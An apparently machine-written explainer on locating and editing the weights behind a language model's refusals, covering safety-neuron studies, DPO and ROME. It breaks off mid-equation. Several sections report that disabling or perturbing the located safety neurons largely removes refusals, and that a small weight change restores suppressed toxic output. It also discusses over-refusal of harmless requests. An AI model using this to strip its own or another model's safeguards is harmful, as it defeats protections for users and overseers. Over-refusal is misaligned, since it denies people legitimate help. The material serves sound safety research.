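# Changing a language model's values or refusals by editing a small, located set of weights

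## The model's weights, fine-tuning, and what a precise edit must achieve

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Its weights are the stored numbers that determine this computation, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines.

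Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which may shift every weight a little. Some researchers have instead tried to find the small set of weights responsible for a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user, and change only those. Whether this can work depends on how the behaviour is spread across the network's weights and on how strict the standard for success is.

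### One token's path through a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its state. This list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the state as a running sum of the token's original encoding and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's state into probabilities for the next token.

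In the question "Which products must I never mix with bleach?", each layer of the model updates the state of the token "bleach" in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. One head might copy information from "never" into the state of "bleach", and another might copy information from "mix". The heads work in parallel, and each adds its output to the state. The MLP layer then updates the state using no further information from the other tokens.

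The MLP layer takes three steps. An up-projection multiplies the state by a matrix and produces a longer list, typically four times as long, with one number for each neuron. A nonlinearity then changes each number separately (the simplest kind sets negative numbers to zero), which gives the neurons' activations. Finally a down-projection, a second matrix, brings the list back to the length of the state, and the layer adds the result to the state. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the whole operation as one sum, leaving out constant terms:

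$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the state, $k_i$ the weights that read into neuron $i$, $f$ the nonlinearity, and $v_i$ the weights the neuron writes with. The neuron's activation, $f(x \cdot k_i)$, is a single number. A neuron therefore only adds one fixed vector to the state, in an amount that depends on the prompt. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum and interprets it as retrieval from a store of vectors. The small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a state with 768 entries and 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. That makes almost 37,000 neurons, each with 768 weights for reading and 768 for writing.

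Newer models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two reading vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation is the product $\sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)$, where $\sigma$ is again a nonlinearity. The writing half of the neuron is unchanged.

People can make some sense of individual neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues took 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as passages about television shows or passages ending in a time range. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) computed which tokens each neuron's output vector makes more likely. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators linked 37% of the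 top tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. MLP layers also hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, so they are a natural place to search for weights to edit.

### Changing activations and changing weights

An operator can intervene in this formula by altering a neuron's activation while the model processes a prompt, but has to repeat the change for each new prompt. The best-known method of this kind adds a steering vector, a chosen direction, to the state at some layer. The operator can instead alter $k_i$ or $v_i$, and the change then persists in every later run.

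In simple cases, changing an activation at run time and changing a weight have the same effect. Doubling a neuron's activation is equivalent to doubling its writing vector, since $(2a)v = a(2v)$. When Geva, Caciularu and colleagues increased the contributions of ten vectors in GPT-2, toxicity in its output fell by almost half. Someone with access to the weights could permanently build in a similar fixed multiplier. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) prefer weight changes for practical use, because run-time controls add computation and complicate deployment. However, a permanent weight change also applies to prompts nobody thought to test.

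Research often uses both activation changes and weight edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) restored single activations in a disrupted run to find where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote weights there with a method called ROME.

### Ordinary retraining

The baseline for comparison is full fine-tuning. For each training example, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

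In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the answers they want, and it learns to reproduce those answers token by token. Preference training works on whole answers. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three phases. Developers first do supervised fine-tuning. They then ask people to choose the better answer in each of many pairs and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. Last, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the model produced in the first phase.

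Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, minimizes this quantity over pairs made up of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to a prompt $x$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

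Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the new model can move from the starting model.

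All of these methods can train every weight or freeze most of them. The most popular way to freeze most of them is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ sometimes as low as one. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of about three.

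Fine-tuning can change many weights even when it trains few numbers. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with $r = 1$ trains 8,192 numbers but can change all 16.8 million entries, so its edits are not local.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The two performed equally well in supervised fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at $r = 1$. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices, and in some settings when training used large batches. Anyone who recommends a local edit because it takes little compute therefore has to compare it with LoRA as well as with full fine-tuning.

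### The case for a local edit, and what it assumes

Behrouzi and colleagues argue for precise edits in safety training, which developers have to repeat whenever a model or a policy changes. Repeating it with full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, usually about ten times as many processors as running the same model, according to Thinking Machines. LoRA takes less compute, but it adapts whole layers or matrices without regard to which parts produce refusals. Behrouzi and colleagues instead train only "safety neurons", which a localization method links to refusing harmful requests. The resulting change is small enough to store separately and audit, adds no computation at run time, and leaves the rest of the network as it was.

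Across ten text models, they trained an average of 0.4 million parameters, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning. They tested the models on harmful requests phrased to get around refusals. The attack success rate, which is the share of these requests that got a harmful answer, fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. Full fine-tuning reduced it to 1.0% and LoRA to 7.6%.

Advocates can also point out that some local edits need little data, though the amount varies a lot. ROME rewrites a fact using a single new statement and some generic text, whereas Behrouzi and colleagues used 20,000 examples.

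Changing a behaviour by editing a small set of weights assumes that the behaviour depends on few weights and that those weights do little else. If refusal were spread over the whole network, a small edit would miss most of it. If the weights that produce refusals also helped the model answer chemistry questions, changing them would make those answers worse.

General findings about neurons are a reason for caution about the second part. The neurons in the Wikipedia model responded to an average of 3.6 distinct patterns each. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the state as it has dimensions, so their contributions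 have to overlap. A small, separate set of weights for refusal could still exist in such a network, but one would have to show this for each behaviour and each model.

### Six tests of an edit

Suppose a company finds that its assistant will explain how to make poisonous gas from household cleaning products. The company wants the assistant to refuse these requests but still tell people which products to keep apart and what to do if they have breathed in fumes. This is hard because the dangerous requests and the safety questions share most of their vocabulary and much of their chemistry.

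| Test | What it measures | A pass for the cleaning-products assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The edit works on the inputs used to make it | It refuses the requests for gas recipes that the company used in making the edit |
| Generalization | The edit works on different inputs that it should affect | It refuses the same request in other words, in another language or inside a story |
| Specificity | The edit leaves alone the inputs it should not affect | It gives the same good advice as before on storage, ventilation and first aid |
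| Persistence | The edit holds after further training on something else | It still refuses after the company fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations |
| Over-refusal | How often the model refuses harmless requests | It answers "How do I kill the mould in my shower?" |
| General ability | Performance on unrelated tasks | It does as well as before at arithmetic, coding and reading comprehension |

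Several of these tests come from work on editing facts. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the original three as reliability, generalizability and locality, which correspond to success, generalization and specificity. *SCAN* (2026) adds general ability, measured with broad benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) measures general ability with five benchmarks, because many successive edits may weaken abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

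An edit can easily pass a specificity test if the questions are far enough from the edited fact. On one older benchmark, Meng and colleagues checked each edited model on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%, and after editing by seven different methods the scores all lay between 23.2% and 24.9%, so the test barely distinguished the methods. They then built a harder test that asked about neighbouring subjects. After editing the model to say, falsely, that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, they asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan, and found that two of the methods had made the model place him in medicine too.

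Fine-tuning a single layer did especially badly on this harder test. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the edit succeeded every time and carried over to 96.6% of paraphrases. But the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. For the cleaning-products assistant, the neighbours are the questions about storage and first aid. Testing it on unrelated questions, such as ones about French history, would reveal very little of this damage.

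Evaluations need to measure over-refusal separately because a model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of chat models in 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Lambert attributes this largely to developers' choices about data and about how to balance safety and usefulness, and warns against blaming the training method alone. If that is right, editing fewer weights will not by itself prevent over-refusal. To guard against it, Behrouzi and colleagues matched their harmful training prompts with an equal number of harmless ones, paired with helpful answers.

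The usual criteria for factual edits don't include persistence through further training, but it matters a great deal for refusals because companies routinely fine-tune models that others have already made safe. Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten models that had been fine-tuned for uses such as medicine, finance and programming. The average attack success rate was 53.8%, up from 44.5% in the models they started from. The effect varied by model, with the rate falling from 40.5% to 32.1% for a Russian-language version of Llama-3.2-1B and rising from 25.7% to 58.0% for a version of Phi-4-mini trained on reasoning and science in Chinese.

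## Where refusal sits in the weights and how it is located

Developers teach a model to refuse through the same supervised and preference training that shapes the rest of its behaviour. Comparing the weights before and after this training shows which ones changed, but a weight can change for reasons unrelated to refusal, and refusal can also depend on weights that didn't change. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods for locating the parts of a network that refusal depends on. These methods generally show that a small part of the network has a large effect, but different methods identify different parts.

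### How many weights training changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning. Across seven algorithms and ten models, they concluded that this training changes roughly 5% to 30% of the weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

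The changed weights are spread across the model. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, almost every matrix had a similar share of them. The changes to a typical matrix also had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, unlike the low-rank changes that LoRA makes.

The researchers then repeated two training runs from the start, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better on every test. The final weights matched those from full training for 94% of weights in the DPO run and 90.5% in a run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method they used for mathematics. Much of this agreement follows from the set-up, because the frozen weights had the same values at the end of both runs. Which weights change also depends partly on chance. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about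 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected from random selection.

All these figures depend on what counts as "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a much stricter tolerance, the unchanged share in one model trained with PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, dropped from 81% to 52%. In another model, 47% of the weights changed even at the 0.00001 tolerance, well above the 5% to 30% range.

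Numerical rounding explains a large part of the effect. The models in these comparisons store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding to this format erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which smaller changes add up. When *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured that copy during reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight model, only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same after an update, and rounding hid most of the changes to the rest.

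Supervised fine-tuning goes through the same rounding, so rounding alone doesn't explain why reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. One factor is that developers usually take smaller steps in reinforcement learning, because large ones make it unstable. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the data matter too. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training on a model's own filtered answers left about 90% unchanged. Small steps and text to which the model already assigns high probability both produce small updates, which rounding removes.

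*The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a definition of "unchanged" that accounts for this rounding. It found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% in supervised fine-tuning. The contrast between the two methods is therefore better supported than the specific range of 5% to 30%. The even spread across layers is less certain, because in the models that *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examined, most of the changes from reinforcement learning fell in the intermediate layers. The number of changed weights in those models also grew as training went on.

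These results do little to narrow down which weights to edit to change refusals. Even 5% of an eight-billion-weight model is 400 million weights, about a thousand times as many as Behrouzi and colleagues trained on average with NeST. Several of the runs trained models to do mathematics, and none of the comparisons isolated refusal.

### How DPO reduces toxic output

Two studies looked at a narrower behaviour and traced the change through the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's state in the last layer. The classifier's weights give a direction for toxicity in that state. They then searched for neurons whose writing vectors point in nearly the same direction. Many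 of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely, and subtracting just one of them from the state reduced toxicity.

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score dropped from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed. Each part of the network, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly aligned. The model could still write toxic text, but the toxic neurons now activated less.

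This happened because many small changes in the earlier layers shifted the state before it reached the toxic neurons, so it matched their reading vectors less well. Part of the shift came from neurons that look inactive. GPT-2's nonlinearity turns many negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero, so these neurons still subtract a little of their writing vector from the state. DPO had slightly adjusted a great many of those vectors. Lee and colleagues also showed that a small change to the weights could bring the toxic output back, which confirmed that the ability to produce it had survived training.

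Reduced activation of a few toxic neurons explains only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The share was largest in GPT-2 medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues had proposed the explanation.

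To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution to the toxic direction had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i v_i - m_i' v_i'\right)\cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the neuron's average activation and writing vector before DPO, $m_i'$ and $v_i'$ are their values afterwards, and $w$ is the toxic direction. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron pushes the state less towards toxicity than it did before DPO. Between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons had a positive value. The others pushed slightly more towards toxicity than before, and together they offset most of the first group's improvement.

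When the researchers copied over the new activations of all neurons with a positive value, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two of the models and almost as far in the other two. But this changed about half of all MLP neurons, or about 239,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Lee and colleagues had suggested that the changes were small and widespread because DPO penalizes drifting far from the starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues later tested such a penalty in another reinforcement learning method and found that it barely affected how many weights changed, with 69.8% unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Their experiment did not trace how the changed weights affected toxicity, so it weakens Lee and colleagues' suggestion but does not rule it out.

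Declining a dangerous request is also a different task from avoiding insults while continuing a sentence, so refusal could be more localized than toxicity. Several studies have looked for refusal directly.

### Comparing activations in two models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared a model's activations before and after safety training. They took Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, gave each supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and then used DPO to make its answers less harmful. Their method for ranking the MLP neurons has four steps:

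1. Give the less safe model, which has had only the supervised fine-tuning, a set of prompts and save its answers.
2. Run both models over the same prompts and saved answers, and record every neuron's activation at each token of the answer.
3. Calculate how much each neuron's activation differs between the models.
4. Rank the neurons by this difference.

Both models process identical text, so any difference comes from the safety training and not from the wording. The score for neuron $i$ is the root mean square of the differences:

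$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i(t)-a_i'(t)\right)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation at answer token $t$ in the less safe model, $a_i'(t)$ is the activation in the safer model, and $T$ is the total number of answer tokens. Running 200 prompts gave about 40,000 activations for each neuron.

Suppose the company with the cleaning-products assistant applies this method to three neurons whose roles are already known. The apology neuron makes "sorry" more likely, the list neuron makes a numbered list of instructions more likely, and the poison neuron responds to any text about toxic substances. The prompt is a request for a gas recipe, and the answer is two tokens long.

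| Neuron | Activations in the less safe model | Activations in the safer model | Differences | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 | 1 |
| List | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Poison | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.1, 1.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 3 |

The apology neuron's score is $\sqrt{(0.8^2+0.6^2)/2}\approx 0.71$. The poison neuron has by far the highest activations, but it ranks last because safety training hardly affected it.

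A high score shows only that a neuron behaves differently in the safer model. The difference might be a by-product of the change that causes the refusals. To test for this, Chen and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one run with those from another. Meng and colleagues used a similar method to search for facts in GPT. At each token of the answer, Chen and colleagues ran the safer model on the text so far and copied the chosen neurons' activations into the less safe model, which then produced the next token. In the example, they would copy in the apology neuron's 0.9 and see whether the less safe model now refused.

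Patching about 20,000 neurons was enough for the less safe models to reach over 90% of the safer models' performance. That is 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Patching an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect. Repeating the training with five different random seeds produced sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

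The 90% figure appears to compare the final safety scores with each other. Another measure is the share of the gap between the two models that patching closed. Based on the published scores, patching closed 102% of the gap for Llama-2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma on BeaverTails, the main set of test questions. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, it closed 81%, 82% and 71%. The effect carries over to new prompts, but it is weaker there.

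A neuron's activation depends on everything earlier in the network, so each copied activation also carries the effect of safety training on the earlier layers. Changing 5% of the weights therefore might not reproduce most of the safer behaviour, even though copying 5% of the activations can. The training method Chen and colleagues used may also have favoured a localized result, since it learns one multiplier for each MLP neuron and leaves the original weights unchanged. They say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect the safety neurons.

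The neurons the researchers found weren't obviously about safety. In Llama-2, the highest-ranked ones make food words, conjunctions and closing brackets more likely. Many of the neurons also mattered for helpfulness. About 15,000 were also in the set that the same method found for a model trained to be helpful. Copying the helpful model's activations for these shared neurons into the safer model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. An edit that pushes these neurons towards safety could therefore make the cleaning-products assistant less useful on ordinary questions.

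### Removing neurons from a single model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, needed only the finished model to locate safety neurons. They also searched the attention layers, which Chen and colleagues had left out. They used "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any single row or column of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer.

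Their method measures how much a layer's output would change if one neuron were missing. For a request $x$ and a neuron $N$ in layer $i$, the importance is

$$I_N(x)=\left\lVert h_{\setminus N,i}(x)-h_i(x)\right\rVert_2$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the model's state after the layer and $h_{\setminus N,i}(x)$ is the state after the same layer without the neuron. The double bars stand for the length of the difference. A neuron counts as active for a request if its importance reaches a threshold $\epsilon$, and it counts as a safety neuron if it is active for every request in a collection of harmful ones.

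Testing neurons one at a time would take far too long, so a faster method calculates the effect of removing each one. For an MLP neuron, the size of the change at a given token equals the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its writing vector. For attention, the method estimates how much the removal would alter the pattern that determines which tokens the layer draws information from.

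The researchers applied the method to the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The paper gives the share of safety neurons as under 1%, about 0.5% and 0.1% of all parameters in different places. In Llama-2, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention layers. As a check, the researchers disabled the safety neurons. Refusals became much weaker in all three models, while general ability changed little. Disabling the same number of random neurons hardly affected refusals. The safety neurons in the early layers seemed to matter most.

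Some of the concentration in attention may come from the shortcut, which measures a change in the layer's output for MLP neurons and a change in the attention pattern for attention neurons. The same threshold applies to both, so how many neurons of each kind pass it depends partly on the scales of the two measurements.

In the invented example, this method ranks the neurons differently from the comparison of two models. Suppose that all three writing vectors have length 1, and that the safer model's activations while reading the request are the first ones listed for it in the table. The importance scores are then 2.1 for the poison neuron, 0.9 for the apology neuron and 0.7 for the list neuron. With $\epsilon = 1$, only the poison neuron would qualify, even though safety training had hardly changed it.

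### Scoring individual weights

A newer method scores each weight by how much changing it would be likely to affect safety. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, give the model a set of harmful requests and have a second model judge the answers. The average probability that the judge assigns to "safe" is the model's safety value, $\mathcal{S}$. The score for a weight $\theta_i$ is

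$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\,\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{S}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

where ESI stands for "expected safety impact". The derivative is the rate at which the safety value changes as the weight changes. The other factor, $\sigma(\theta_i)$, is a standard deviation that estimates how far the weight is likely to move during fine-tuning. Their product approximates the resulting change in safety, as long as the movement is small.

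Calculating the derivative takes extra work because a model's answer is a sequence of distinct tokens. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves all of them the same, so the safety value seems not to change. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each token with a weighted blend of all the tokens the model might have chosen, which changes smoothly with the weights. They translate the blend into the judge's vocabulary by matching identical tokens, then work backwards from the judge's verdict to calculate the derivative for each weight in the original model.

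Earlier scores often multiplied a weight's derivative by the weight's own size instead of the typical spread of weights in its matrix, which can change the ranking. For example, in a matrix with a typical spread of 0.02, one weight might be 0.001 with a derivative of 0.5, and another might be 0.1 with a derivative of 0.05. Multiplying by size gives 0.0005 and 0.005, so the larger weight ranks first, while multiplying by the spread gives 0.01 and 0.001, so the smaller weight does. Using the spread makes more sense if fine-tuning can move a tiny weight about as far as a large one.

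Qi and colleagues tested their score by adding random noise to the highest-ranked weights. This weakened refusals much more than adding noise to randomly chosen weights, or to weights ranked by any of four earlier methods, including that of Zhao and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because that score is designed to predict the effect of small changes, whereas Zhao and colleagues chose neurons by the effect of removing them.

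The location varied with the type of model. In ordinary transformers, the highest-scoring weights were mainly in the middle layers, especially in the attention heads' value matrices, which determine what information a head copies. In "mixture of experts" models, where each MLP layer contains many smaller networks and uses only a few for each token, the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the MLPs of the later layers. A location found in one model may therefore be of little use in another.

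Ranking parts one by one can miss groups that matter only in combination. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, search for a whole set at once. They attach a switch to each part of the network, which can be a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a layer, and use gradient descent to learn which switches should be on. The general form of their objective is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{full}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{masked}}\right)+\lambda\sum_u m_u$$

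The first term measures how far the reduced network's output differs from the full network's. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each switch $m_u$ that remains on. For safety behaviour, the search selected 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing them largely eliminated the model's refusals and preserved most of its general ability.

### Why the methods disagree

Chen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues all report that a small part of the network has a large effect on safety, but they point to different parts:

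| Study | What it ranks | Size of the selected set | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | 2.9% to 5.7% of MLP neurons | Deep layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, first and last layers in Gemma |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of attention and MLP matrices | Under 1% of parameters | Early layers, mostly attention |
| Qi and colleagues | Individual weights | Chosen by the user, for example 1% | Middle layers in ordinary transformers, late layers in mixture-of-experts models |

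The percentages are hard to compare because the units differ. Each MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B has two reading vectors and one writing vector, each with 4,096 weights, so Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons contain about 250 million weights. That is less than 4% of the model but several times the size of Zhao and colleagues' set. The locations also partly reflect where the researchers searched. Chen and colleagues could not have found anything in the attention layers because they neither trained those layers nor ranked their parts.

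The number of safety neurons also depends on a cutoff the researchers choose. Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 neurons because patching had by then recovered most of the safer behaviour. Zhao and colleagues find fewer neurons with a higher $\epsilon$. They also find fewer with a longer list of harmful requests, because a neuron has to be active for all of them. In *SafeSeek*, a higher $\lambda$ increases the penalty for keeping each part. None of these methods has yet shown that a network contains a definite number of safety neurons with a clear gap between them and the rest.

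Repeating the search with different harmful prompts also produces a substantially different set of weights, even with the same method and model. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) located safety weights with ten different datasets. It measured the overlap between two sets as the number of weights they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across methods and models. It was 0.29 in one case where the method selected the top 1% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two random selections of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so searches with different datasets do find some of the same weights.

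This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that patching also works on new datasets. Several different sets of neurons may each be able to produce refusals. If so, a successful test of one set is little evidence that it is the only one.

The methods may also be locating two different functions. To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to detect that the topic is dangerous and then produce a refusal. In the invented example, the poison neuron does the first and the apology neuron does the second. Disabling either could stop the model from refusing, so an experiment that only counts refusals can't distinguish them. But the poison neuron also responds when someone asks what to do after breathing in fumes, so editing it could make the model's answer to that question worse.

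Comparing a model before and after safety training tends to filter out neurons that already detected dangerous topics before the training. A method that uses only harmful requests and only the finished model does not filter them out. Zhao and colleagues interpret the neurons they found as mainly detecting threats, and suggest that this is why so many are in the attention layers. They also found that the safety neurons for any two of the five languages they tested typically overlapped by less than 30%. This may be because many of these neurons help the model read requests in a particular language, but the model could also have separate refusal neurons for each language.

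Harmless prompts on the same topics would help to separate the two functions. For the cleaning-products assistant, researchers could compare requests for gas recipes with questions about storage and first aid, and set aside neurons that are equally active for both. In the ten-dataset comparison, researchers took a broader approach and removed weights that were also important for general tasks. For Llama-2, the overlap between datasets then fell from 0.29 to 0.18, which suggests that part of the original overlap came from weights the model needs for many kinds of text. Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they excluded from their safety set the neurons their method also found using Wikipedia articles. They report that this left too few safety neurons to keep the model fully safe through later training.

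## Rewriting one fact with a rank-one change: ROME and its successors

The best-developed formulas for editing weights come from research on simple facts. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (its location) and an object (Seattle). An edit replaces the object with another, such as Paris. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, does this by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit later extended the approach to thousands of facts.

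### Tracing where a fact comes from

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the runs go as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all of its states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the encodings of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
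3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. The indirect effect of a state $h$ is the size of this recovery:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{\text{restored } h}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

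The researchers averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, predicted correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a difference of 18.5 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject recovered at most 8.7 of those 18.5 points, at layer 15.

They then restored only the MLP layers' output at that token, or only the attention heads' output. The MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve a subject's properties once the model has read its full name, and that attention in later layers copies the information to the end of the prompt.

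This identifies a region of the network rather than a single layer. Restoring one MLP layer's output had almost no effect, so the 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring layers, about a fifth of the network. Even that recovered only about a third of the lost probability. The important token also varies. For "Windows Media Player", the model retrieved the manufacturer at "Windows" rather than at the last word.

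ROME edits only one layer, because Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store the fact. When they tried the edit at different layers, it carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, within the region identified by causal tracing. But later experiments showed that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

### Treating a matrix as a memory

ROME edits $W$, the down-projection matrix of an MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that stores key-value pairs. The key $k$ is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations, and the value $v = Wk$ is the resulting output. Geva and colleagues had instead used "key" to mean the weights that read into a single neuron.

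Suppose that training has stored many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. If $W$ fits these pairs with the smallest possible squared error, it satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. The edit needs a new matrix $\hat W$ that sends one chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$ and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can. The standard method for minimizing under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives

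$$\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

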